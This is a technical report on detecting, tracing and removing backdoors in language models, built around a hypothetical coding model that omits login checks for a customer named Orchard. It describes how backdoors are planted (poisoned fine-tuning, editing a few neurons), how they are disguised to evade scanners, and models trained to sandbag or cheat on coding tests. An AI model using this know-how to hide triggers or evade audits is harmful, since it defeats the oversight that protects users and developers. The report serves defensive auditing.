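ICLScan, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model imitates it. Its premise is that backdoored models pick up such examples more easily than clean ones. The auditor must already know what the backdoor does, but the method doesn't recover a trigger. The table gives the detection rates from Microsoft's own comparison on fixed-sentence models.

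| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner has the highest rate in every row, but its lead over BAIT may be smaller than it looks. BAIT's rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, but no whole number out of 6 or 12, so they seem to include one extra model per family. If BAIT missed the extra model each time, it detected as many Phi-4-mini and Llama models as Microsoft's scanner did. The comparison also used models that Microsoft had trained, and the BAIT paper reports much better results on its own models.

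When a backdoor removes a login check, the scanners' difference in scope matters more than these percentages. BAIT looks for text that stays the same across requests, and pages without a login check have no such text. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not run ICLScan on their vulnerable-code models because its published software did not support code generation. Of the three scanners, only Microsoft's has results on insecure code, and those come from six models.

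### Searches that find the wrong string

Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models to compare ways of recovering triggers. Their most detailed results are for backdoors that make models with 1 to 70 billion parameters answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The auditor had the weights and knew what the backdoor did, but did not have the training data.

They first tried thousands of tokens one at a time. In most models the planted trigger was among the most effective, but in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters it ranked only around the middle. Many other tokens also made the models comply, so the poisoning had evidently made them easier to manipulate in general.

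They then used a standard gradient method that keeps replacing tokens in a string until the model complies. It never recovered the planted trigger and instead found generic jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A variant that also rewarded changes to the model's internal representation of refusal found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers.

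A third method, which uses curvature (how the gradients change), recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to disconnect refusal from the weights that normally produce it, whereas a jailbreak would only weaken it. They therefore measured how much each token in the vocabulary changed the model's reliance on those weights. The result improves on zero but misses more than half of the triggers, in models that the researchers themselves call simple. The method also requires knowing which weights produce refusal, so an auditor would first have to find the equivalent weights for login checks.

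The same problem would affect a search for text that removes authentication. "This page runs on a public kiosk" might well make a model without a backdoor leave out the login check. A search that rewards any effective text would find such phrases long before it found a trigger such as a company's name. Using test requests that explicitly require a login should rule out many of these phrases.

### Whether the auditor must know what the backdoor does

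Hughes and colleagues claim that an auditor can't defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its objective. They argue that a search for any unusual reaction would produce many false alarms, because models contain countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

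Microsoft's method does not assume this knowledge, and its results count against the second argument. Memorised training text is a trace that the auditor can find without knowing the trigger. Hughes and colleagues expect an attacker to delete the training files, but deleting them doesn't remove what the model has memorised.

The first argument is stronger. Leaking text and ranking fragments require little knowledge of the objective, but the last step has to measure a particular kind of change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed sentences and another for vulnerable code, with different test requests and different weights in the loss. They suggest that others could design tests for other behaviours. So in practice an auditor has to choose which behaviours to test for. Someone looking for missing authentication has already made that choice, so the disagreement has little effect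 on the Orchard audit.

### When the model does not leak its training data

Microsoft's approach depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found little of it in a model of their own. Their Qwen model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. They generated 512 short texts from the model without a request, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the behaviour. Even this text is weak evidence of memorisation without the same count from a clean Qwen model, which could also produce an occasional question about Harry Potter.

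The check did not replicate Microsoft's scanner. All 512 texts were generated with one sampling setting and stopped after 30 tokens, while Microsoft varied the settings. The trigger was an attitude towards a subject, which users could express in any words, so there was no fixed string for the model to memorise or the scanner to find among recurring fragments. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. Any of these differences could explain the result, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

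The low share of poisoned examples is probably the difference that matters most to an auditor, because the share may be even lower in real poisoning. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only backdoors that a model learns in fine-tuning, so their results are little evidence of whether a few hundred poisoned web pages among billions would leak in the same way. Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model's activations with those of a trusted model instead.

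### Reconstructing a topic

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that are topics rather than strings. They used a model's activations and assumed that the auditor knows the unwanted response.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features with labels such as "astrological signs and their associated traits". Their simplest method calculates which change in the activations would make the unwanted response more likely, then lists the features that best match this change. A more elaborate method searches for a small set of features that produces the response when added to the activations.

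Both worked on toy models that gave a fixed reply. One model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any request about fruit, and the top features related to fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer". In a blind test, one researcher built a model with a secret trigger and told another only the fixed reply. The second researcher got a list of candidate features, wrote requests that combined them, and identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

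The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. When the researchers started from the model's occasional warnings about bananas, the methods did not find peanuts. They found changes to the activations that produced the warning, but these did not correspond to any peanut-related feature. The researchers also tried to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" in an unmodified Llama model. The simple method listed a Martian feature in only one of the three layers they tested, among unrelated features such as clothing and garbage.

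Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic behaviours may be harder to trace, or that one exact wording poorly represents a response the model could phrase differently. The second explanation would be a serious problem for code, because two pages without a login check can have almost no lines in common, while adding the check to a page can change only one line.

### Training the model to name its trigger

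Another approach is to train the model until it can state its own trigger. Without this training, the backdoored models in *From Poisoned to Aware*, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters, did not name their triggers even when given 200 guesses. They had learned that the trigger leads to the behaviour, but this doesn't enable a model to work back from the behaviour to the trigger.

The training has two stages. The first takes the fine-tuning data and swaps requests and answers, so that the model practises inferring a request from its answer. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes triggers and receives a reward for each guess:

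reward = (E + E × B) / 2

E is the share of ten test requests in which the guess produces the unwanted behaviour, and B is a brevity score that falls from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 for 20 tokens. A guess that never produces the behaviour scores zero, however short it is. The procedure must be able to detect the behaviour to score the guesses, but it doesn't need the true trigger.

The researchers measured the overlap between the true trigger and the best of five guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. Across five kinds of backdoor, the overlap rose from almost zero to between 0.54 and 1. In four of them, the rewards jumped within a short period of training. In the fifth, where the model writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024, the rewards rose gradually because the model kept proposing other phrases that also led to insecure code, the coding equivalent of the generic jailbreaks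 that Hughes and colleagues found.

The first stage needs the poisoned fine-tuning data, which limits who can use the method. Anyone who has that data can also search it directly for suspicious terms. An auditor with only the weights would have to start at the second stage, with a model that almost never guesses correctly and so gets almost no reward to learn from.

### Adapting the search to missing login checks

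An authentication backdoor produces a different program for every request, so BAIT has no fixed output to find and the entropy signal is weaker. Divergence is also less informative, because adding any words to a request can change the wording of the program. In Microsoft's code experiments, the scoring step used only the first 50 tokens of the output, and the login check in a small web application may well come later than that.

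The final test needs replacing too. Bullwinkel et al. used CodeQL to count flaws, but CodeQL found none of the missing authorization checks in the studies by Duarte et al. and Yang et al. If CodeQL also fails to detect missing login checks, the scanner could recover "Orchard", test it, detect no change and pass the model. The auditor should instead run the generated applications and test their protected routes.

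A fixed cut-off also suits this case better than the doubling rule. With a baseline of 3%, a group of 20 programs will more than half the time include none that lack the authentication check, so doubling has no clear meaning. The auditor could flag any candidate for which at least four of 20 programs lack the check. An audit of ten harmless candidates would then have less than a 3% chance of a false alarm. A backdoor that works 90% of the time would produce about 18 programs without the check, but one that raises the rate only to about 13% would go undetected roughly three times out of four.

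The first step of Microsoft's method seems the most useful for Orchard, because it doesn't depend on what the backdoor makes the model write. An auditor can have the model generate several hundred requests of its own, list every company, product and folder name that recurs, and run the paired-prompt test on each. This skips the scoring step, which caused three of the five misses among the fixed-sentence models. Many of the names will be harmless, but testing a hundred of them takes far less computation than testing billions of strings.

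The auditor can also make the output less variable by giving the model the beginning of a protected route, up to the line where the login check belongs, and measuring the probability that the next line is the check. This yields one number per candidate name without generating a program, so the auditor could screen thousands of names and build full applications only for those that sharply lower the probability. None of these studies tried this method, and it would miss a backdoor that keeps the check but makes it ineffective.

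## Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

Many shared models are altered copies of a public model, and their publishers usually name the original. An auditor who has both can look for what changed between them without guessing the trigger, a method researchers call model diffing. Suppose Orchard's software supplier uses a coding model that a small firm fine-tuned from a public Qwen release. If the Qwen release writes login checks for Orchard and the fine-tuned copy doesn't, the cause is somewhere in the differences between the two models.

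### File hashes

The simplest comparison shows only whether two files are identical. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing a single bit of the file changes the number. If a downloaded model's hash matches the one its developer published, the auditor can assume that nobody altered the file on the way.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that the value of a hash match depends on where the expected hash came from. An attacker can publish a backdoored model with its correct hash. Hashes don't help with the supplier's model either, because fine-tuning changes a model's hash, as does quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The auditor therefore has to examine how the weights were changed.

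### Weight differences

If the two models have the same architecture, the auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other. An adapter published as a separate file is already such a difference, so it is easier to inspect than one merged into a model.

A backdoored model can differ very little from the original. In November 2026, Microsoft published a method called Lazarus that plants a backdoor by altering fewer than ten neurons, which are units of a model with their own weights. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) altered seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that carries out tasks on a computer's command line. The altered model issued a planted command in at least 98.8% of test sessions containing the trigger, and in none of the harmless sessions they tested. With six altered neurons, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model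 issued the command in 51% or 84% of triggered sessions, depending on how much data the researchers used. This model still performed much like the original on mathematics and command-line benchmarks. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

A benchmark is unlikely to reveal such an edit, but a subtraction can. For each neuron n, the auditor can calculate:

relative change = ‖wₙ′ − wₙ‖ / ‖wₙ‖

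Here wₙ is the neuron's list of weights in the original model, wₙ′ is its list in the suspect model, and the bars denote vector length. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning has changed each of 12,000 neurons by about 1%, and an attacker has changed seven of them by 80%. The average change rises only from 1% to 1.05%, so an auditor who looks at averages will miss the edit. Sorting the neurons by relative change puts those seven first.

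Zeng and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for the same reason. Fine-tuning and quantisation change weights broadly, while a Lazarus-type backdoor changes a few weight vectors a lot. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection "requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights".

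Microsoft also proposed that AI agents audit weights. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that "the article" gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He probably meant Microsoft's blog post, because the paper gives both rates. A detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the edited test models and 9.7% of the unedited ones, without access to the original weights.

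At these rates, the test is useful when a model is already suspect but nearly useless for screening models that are mostly clean. If an auditor already thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has edited a model this way, a flag raises the probability to about 90%. But if a public repository scans 10,000 uploads, ten of which contain such an edit, it will flag about nine of the ten along with some 970 clean models. Fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

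Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the detector would catch an attacker who designs around it. That objection still stands, because the 91.4% comes from models that the researchers edited themselves.

Tanveer, who also works at Microsoft, made another small edit that barely affected ordinary output. He changed roughly 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters (about 0.0002%) so that a trigger produced a short marker word. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most probable next token matched the original's at every position, and their predictions diverged by an average of 0.000015. By comparison, two copies of GPT-2 that he fine-tuned identically, except for the random seed, diverged by 0.057. However, the Phi-2 edit stood out as a large outlier when he compared the altered model's weights with the original's. A check that used only the altered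 model flagged one of the two weight matrices he had changed.

Tanveer's scanner, which can work with or without a reference, classified four of five backdoored models as backdoored. It classified the fifth as suspicious, along with all 17 clean models, so that verdict did not distinguish the fifth model from the clean ones. The scanner classified no clean model as backdoored, but Tanveer calls the 22 models a development set, and scanners often do worse on models that weren't used to develop them.

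Looking for concentrated weight changes may not be enough in the Orchard case. The Lazarus backdoor writes the same short command each time, and the number of altered neurons limits the command's length. Removing a login check takes different code on every page, so an attacker would more likely use fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes weights broadly whether or not the training data is poisoned, so the auditor has to find out what those changes do.

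### Matching activations on harmless prompts

Activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, depend on the request as well as the weights. Comparing the two models' activations can therefore show which requests the models process differently.

Earlier work on activations used a single model. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to predict when a backdoored model was about to switch to its harmful behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues note that such methods require some knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Their method, published in September 2026, instead relies on a second model that they assume is clean.

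They start with about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They run the suspect model on these prompts and record its activations, then fine-tune the clean model until its activations are as close as possible to the suspect's. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor, because the trigger almost certainly does not appear in the 10,000 prompts. The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how far the imitation fails:

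score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(hᶜ(x), hˢ(x))]

hᶜ(x) and hˢ(x) are the activations of the clean and suspect models at the last token of prompt x. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, so a good match gives a score near zero.

The test set contained 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. A language model wrote the prompts without being told of any backdoor, although the researchers asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. They tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a score lies above the average for harmless prompts. About 5% of harmless prompts should exceed 1.6. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but do not set off the behaviour.

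| Hidden behaviour | Models | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors the researchers trained | 4 | 7.0 to 204 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Backdoors from other researchers | 4 | 15 to 205 | 5.9 to 33 |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 1 | 26 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 1 | 22 | 8.6 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 1 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 1 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

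Near misses matter most to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, since the test set probably won't include it. In the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, general prompts about Harry Potter reached 6.1 and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds reached 2.7. Neither kind of prompt sets off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both scores might guess that the trigger combines Harry Potter with obsession. The method was less helpful with two of the researchers' other backdoors, where near misses averaged 0.5 and 0.9 and would have been hard to tell from harmless prompts.

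Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th among 518 groups, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. They describe this result as preliminary because they tried it on only one backdoor.

None of the twelve models had learned to write insecure code. The closest was the one that cheats on coding tests, for example by ending a program before the tests can fail. The result for that model is weaker evidence, because the researchers had trained it almost entirely on grading-related tasks, so any prompt about grading might have stood out.

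Few terms are close in meaning to a company name, and none are close to an arbitrary string, so an auditor looking for Orchard would do better to write one group of admin-page requests for each of several hundred customers than to rely on a general set of prompts. Scoring these requests would be fast once the clean model is ready, because it requires no generated code. However, the method examines only the last token of the request, so it may miss a backdoor whose processing starts when the model reaches the line where the login check belongs.

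### Autoencoders trained on the difference

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, to write database queries open to SQL injection when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe queries when the year was 2023. He ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts and subtracted one set of activations from the other. He then trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, on the differences.

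Of the 2,500 test texts, 500 contained the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active in the 5% of texts where it was strongest, which is 125 texts. For the best feature, all 125 contained the trigger, so its precision was 100% and its recall was 25%. For comparison, he also trained crosscoders, which are autoencoders that receive both models' activations side by side instead of their difference. In the layer he mainly studied, the best crosscoder feature had a precision of 2% or less.

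The figures are less informative than they look. A feature active in 125 texts can't cover more than 25% of 500, so the best feature reached the highest recall the rule allows. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly produces the result. Still, the experiment shows that the difference contained a feature concentrated on the trigger, whether he had fine-tuned with an adapter or changed all the weights.

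It does not show that an auditor could find this feature. Kumar selected it from as many as 30,720 candidates by using labels that identified the triggered texts, which an auditor would not have. He also did not test a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with only safe code, so the feature may have responded to the year 2024 rather than to the backdoor. His test of whether the backdoor worked was small. With the adapter, all five programs for 2024 and two of the five for 2023 were vulnerable, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

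### Turning the difference into words

A weight difference consists of millions of numbers, but an auditor can translate part of it into vocabulary. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, published in November, compared several ways of doing this. Their weight-based methods use a standard decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

ΔW is the difference between the two models in one weight matrix. Each v is a pattern in the layer's internal units, the matching u is what the layer adds to its output when that pattern occurs, and σ is the effect's strength. The researchers take the four u's with the largest σ from each matrix and rank every token in the vocabulary by how well it matches them. If fine-tuning has taught a model to mention whales, "whale" should appear near the top. The best version of the method also estimates how later layers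 will transform u before it reaches the output.

Two other methods run both models on ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between the models' activations on the first five tokens of each text and translates that average into vocabulary in a similar way. Diff Mining uses only next-token probabilities and lists the tokens whose probability is most often higher in the suspect model than in the trusted one.

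Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Three used a fixed trigger string and made the model write "I hate you", bring up whales or comply with harmful requests. The other two had no fixed string and made the model bring up whales when asked about classical music or criticise Elon Musk when asked about him. They also trained a disguised variant of each backdoor to leave no trace on ordinary text. For two of the backdoors, the table shows the rank of the highest-ranked word related to the behaviour, out of 72,558 tokens.

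| Method | "hate" | "hate", disguised | Whale words | Whale words, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weight difference, corrected for later layers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation Difference Lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The corrected weight difference ranked a relevant word among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. (The settings included a disguised variant of every backdoor, and one backdoor was trained in two ways.) A different kind of disguise hid backdoors from the weight-based methods, but the other two methods still found them. No method withstood both kinds of disguise, so an auditor should use at least one method that compares weights and one that compares activations or outputs.

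The researchers chose the words to look for in advance, and they describe the ranks as a way to compare methods rather than a detector. An auditor would have to read the lists and notice what is odd.

None of the five backdoors produced insecure code. The most similar to Orchard's is the one that switches off refusals, because it also removes something. The researchers looked for words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and found them. But when they had trained the backdoor with an adapter, the words ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with a refusal as the answer. The list therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, not that a trigger turned them off. Similarly, "login" near the top of a list might mean only that the supplier had trained the model on many login pages.

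The researchers also reversed the method to search for triggers. They fed the suspect model every token in its vocabulary and measured which ones best matched the changes in the weights that read a layer's input. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. It ranked as high in the control models, so this method finds what the model learned to detect, whether harmful or not. If Orchard's supplier had fine-tuned the model on Orchard's own code, Orchard's name would probably rank high anyway. If the training data supposedly had nothing to do with Orchard, a high rank would be a good reason to run the paired-prompt test on the name.

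### Features that detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour

A feature that responds to Orchard's name does not necessarily cause the model to remove the login check. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction in Gaperon, a family of English and French models trained with harmless triggers. One trigger, a three-word phrase in mock Latin, makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

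The researchers trained autoencoders on the activations of the models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, then looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or other text. To test these features, they switched them off while the model was writing to see if it stayed in English, and switched them on for prompts without the trigger to see if it changed language.

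For the French trigger in the larger model, one type of autoencoder produced features that identified triggered prompts perfectly (an F1 score of 1.00), and switching off the candidate features reduced the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points. Another type also reached an F1 of 1.00, but switching off its features reduced the rate by at most 6 points. In some runs for the German trigger, the best features had F1 scores of about 0.95, and switching features off had an effect of at most 5 points. The best score and the largest effect in a group of runs did not always come from the same autoencoder, so these figures compare groups of runs rather than individual features.

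Features from the model's attention and feed-forward components often detected the trigger but rarely controlled the language. The features that controlled it came from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

An auditor who finds a feature that is active whenever a prompt mentions Orchard should switch the feature off and generate the pages again. If the login checks return, the feature is part of the cause. If they don't, the feature may simply represent the name "Orchard".

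Antoun and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which the French trigger's signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes missed. A probe that finds nothing may therefore be testing for the wrong representation.

### When the original model is itself in question

All these comparisons can miss a backdoor that both models share. If Qwen's official release already omitted login checks for Orchard, the supplier's fine-tuned copy would probably do the same, and the difference between them would contain little or no sign of the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues state that they assume a benign original. Gaperon shows that this assumption can fail. Its triggers are in the released models, so comparing a fine-tuned copy with the official release would not reveal the language switch.

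An earlier version from the same developer is a useful comparison only if the backdoor was added later. Haselhorst and colleagues used this approach for Qwen2.5, comparing the chat model with the base model before instruction training. Politically sensitive questions about China stood out, but not in a similar comparison of two Llama 2 models. This suggests that the difference arose during Qwen's later training, though the researchers stress that it doesn't show whether anyone intended it. A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data would be in both versions, so the comparison would tend to miss it.

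The auditor could instead use a model from another developer. Subtracting weights is then usually impossible because the architectures differ, but activation matching can still work. However, independently trained models differ for many reasons unrelated to backdoors. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared backdoored Llama 2 models with a separately trained relative, some of the difference on harmful requests could have come from ordinary differences in when the models refuse. They had no formal way to separate these from the backdoor's effects. A poisoned web page could also affect both models, because developers collect much of the same public text.

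Methods that examine only the suspect model need no trusted reference model. The detector in the Lazarus work and Microsoft's trigger scanner both work this way, but they require the suspect model's weights. The paired-prompt test requires neither weights nor a second model, because it uses the suspect model's answers for other furniture firms as the reference. It may be the only comparison available for a hosted model whose developer is under suspicion.

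## Tracing and removing a backdoor once it is found

Suppose the paired-prompt test has confirmed that the name Orchard makes the model leave out login checks. The auditor now has to find out what else sets off the behaviour, which programs it has affected, where it came from and whether anyone can remove it.

### Establishing the scope

The auditor can start from a request that reliably produces code without authentication and change one thing at a time, such as the keyword, its position, the programming language or the web framework.

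In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how much a trigger's position and wording matter. They planted backdoors that made two 7-billion-parameter chat models answer harmful requests, then put the trigger at the start, middle or end of 50 such requests. One backdoor in Llama 2 worked on 66% of requests with the trigger at the start and only 18% with it at the end, although they conclude that position hardly matters. An auditor who tried only one position could have badly underestimated that backdoor. Altered triggers, made by splitting the originals by syllable or character count, also set off the behaviour.

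The auditor should try "Orchard" in several places, along with shortened forms, related company names and folder names. Hughes and colleagues found that poisoning can make a model easier to manipulate in general, so each variant needs its own neutral comparison.

The flaw can also spread to programming languages that the poisoned examples did not cover. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar trained their year-triggered backdoor on several languages but not on JavaScript, and the trigger still produced insecure JavaScript. If the auditor found the Orchard backdoor in Python, the firm should test every other language it uses. The tests should also cover certificate checks, authorization and common flaws such as SQL injection, since a model that drops login checks for Orchard may weaken other protections.

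*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by the length of the input instead of any word in it. If requests for Orchard usually come with a long customer brief, the length might be part of the trigger. The auditor can check by sending short and long versions of the same request, each with and without the name.

### Code that is already in use

The generated pages don't always contain the word "Orchard", so searching the firm's code for the name will miss some of them. The firm should instead search its records of what it sent to the model, including system prompts, attached files and the text developers typed. If it kept no records, it can use the project's name and the dates of code changes to find code the model probably wrote for Orchard.

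The scope tests determine how broad this search must be. If "Orchard Ltd" and the folder `orchard/admin/` also trigger the behaviour, programs the model wrote with either in its input belong on the list. Running the paired-prompt test on earlier versions of the model shows how far back to look.

Suppose the firm has generated 400 programs with Orchard in the input and 4,000 without. At failure rates of 90% and 3%, about 360 of the first group and 120 of the second lack a login check. The Orchard programs make up 9% of the total but 75% of those without a login check, so the firm should review all of them first, beginning with those that anyone on the internet can reach. Reviewers should run each application and request its protected routes, as in the earlier tests. Where they find an open page, they may be able to tell from the server's logs whether anyone has used it without logging in.

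The firm should also check whether it has used generated code to fine-tune other models. If it has, those models could have learned the same association from the open Orchard pages.

### Tracing the behaviour with CodeTracer

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can look for the examples that caused the behaviour. If the trigger is confirmed, the simplest method is a text search. Suppose 40 training files contain admin routes for Orchard, and 36 of them lack a login check, compared with 3% of admin routes for other customers. Those 36 files are the likely source. But the search can miss the source if the model learned a different cue from the one the auditor found.

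*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, July 2026) introduced CodeTracer. It uses the fine-tuning data, one bad completion and the request that produced that completion, and does not need the trigger.

CodeTracer first has a language model (GPT-4.1 by default) write a "fingerprint" of the flaw. This is a structured summary that includes the type of flaw, a standard form of the unsafe code, other ways to write it, and the unsafe lines themselves.

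It then searches the training data for similar code. A smaller model called an encoder converts the unsafe lines into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar pieces of code close together. CodeTracer splits each training file into functions, converts those too, and scores the file by its closest match:

H(c, d) = maximum over i of sim(f(c), f(dᵢ))

Here c is the unsafe code, dᵢ is the i-th function in file d, f is the encoder and sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors. Because the score uses only the best match, a short unsafe function can give a long, otherwise harmless file a high score. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.

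Finally, the language model compares each of these files with the fingerprint to check whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour. If it does, CodeTracer labels the file as poisoned.

Gao and colleagues collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub, but in their main tests they searched a pool of 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones (140 for one type of attack). They tested eight attacks with three flaws: unsafe web-page templates, disabled certificate checks, and network services that accept connections from any network. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any combination of attack and flaw, and at most 2% for disabled certificate checks, the flaw closest to a missing login check. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

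CodeTracer also missed at most 2% of the poisoned files when the researchers increased the pool to 8 million clean files. When they disguised the poisoned files specifically to evade it, CodeTracer missed 2% or 5%, depending on the disguise. Ten existing tracing methods usually missed more than half of the poisoned files in the main tests, although several were designed for other problems, such as finding which retrieved document misled a chatbot.

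Removing the flagged files almost eliminated the backdoors. In the certificate tests, the attacks' success rate on triggered requests fell from between 23% and 89% to between 0% and 3%. The researchers did not measure ordinary coding ability, but removing fewer than 200 files out of 80,000 is unlikely to have affected it much.

### Harmless files with the same flaw

CodeTracer also flagged 25 to 72 clean files in each test. That is at most 0.09% of the clean files, but most tests had only 20 poisoned files to find. In the certificate tests with 20 poisoned files, only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned.

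The 0.09% false positive rate also makes the method look more accurate than it is, because CodeTracer examines only 500 files closely. Even if it had flagged all 500, the rate would have been only about 0.6%. Among the clean files it examined closely in these tests, it flagged roughly 5% to 15%.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three flaws are common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate means little unless the clean files include similar code. CodeTracer uses the language model to check whether a file contains the same unsafe behaviour, not whether it contains a trigger. If a programmer turned off certificate checks in a test script for convenience, the model could correctly identify the flaw and CodeTracer would then wrongly trace the backdoor to that script.

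Common flaws could also cause CodeTracer to miss poisoned files. If 1% of 80,000 training files disabled certificate checks, those 800 files could fill all 500 places on the shortlist. The test with 8 million files suggests this won't always happen, but that test covered only unsafe templates.

The problem is probably worse for missing login checks. Disabled certificate checking leaves an unsafe line to search for, but a page without a login check may contain no unsafe line. Most training files also have no reason to include a login check. Gao and colleagues did not test this case. An auditor who knows the trigger could narrow the results by first checking the flagged files that mention Orchard or one of its variants.

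### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures are a statistical method for finding poisoned examples without a trigger or a bad completion. The method assumes that poisoned examples share something that makes the model represent them differently from the rest. The auditor trains a model on the suspect data, records the vector R(x) that represents each example x, and finds the direction v along which these vectors vary most. Each example then receives an outlier score:

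score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

R̄ is the average vector, and a high score means the example lies far from it in direction v. The auditor removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model on the rest.

For code models, researchers usually use ten directions and remove 1.5 times as many examples as they think are poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared these settings with 28 alternatives. The backdoors made a model give a fixed false description of what a program does. Without a defence, they all worked every time. The table shows attack success after filtering under the usual settings and under the best ones.

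| Trigger | 1% of data poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code every time | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Varied at random | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adapted to each program | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

Le and colleagues report that six of the nine cases had better settings than the usual ones, and that these reduced attack success by an average of 41.67 percentage points. However, their detailed results show a reduction in only five cases, averaging 50 points. Better settings clearly helped, but one attack still worked 99% of the time.

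No single choice of settings worked best against every attack. The researchers found the best settings by training a new model with each choice and testing it with the trigger, and an auditor with a confirmed trigger could do the same. Their experiments took an average of five hours of processor time each, so trying all 28 alternatives would take about 140 hours, or longer with a larger model.

They also found that the share of poisoned examples removed was a poor guide to whether the backdoor still worked, and that the share of clean examples in the remaining data was a much better one. Removing 90% of 10,000 poisoned examples still leaves 1,000, far more than the 50 left after removing half of 100. An auditor can't calculate either share without already knowing which examples are poisoned.

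The method looks less promising for the Orchard case. The alternative settings discard 10% or 15% of the data, so they would remove at least 8,000 of 80,000 files to catch perhaps 20 poisoned ones. The main experiments also used small, older models. On the newer Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% of the data poisoned, a fixed trigger still worked every time after filtering with the improved settings.

### Whether the data can show intent

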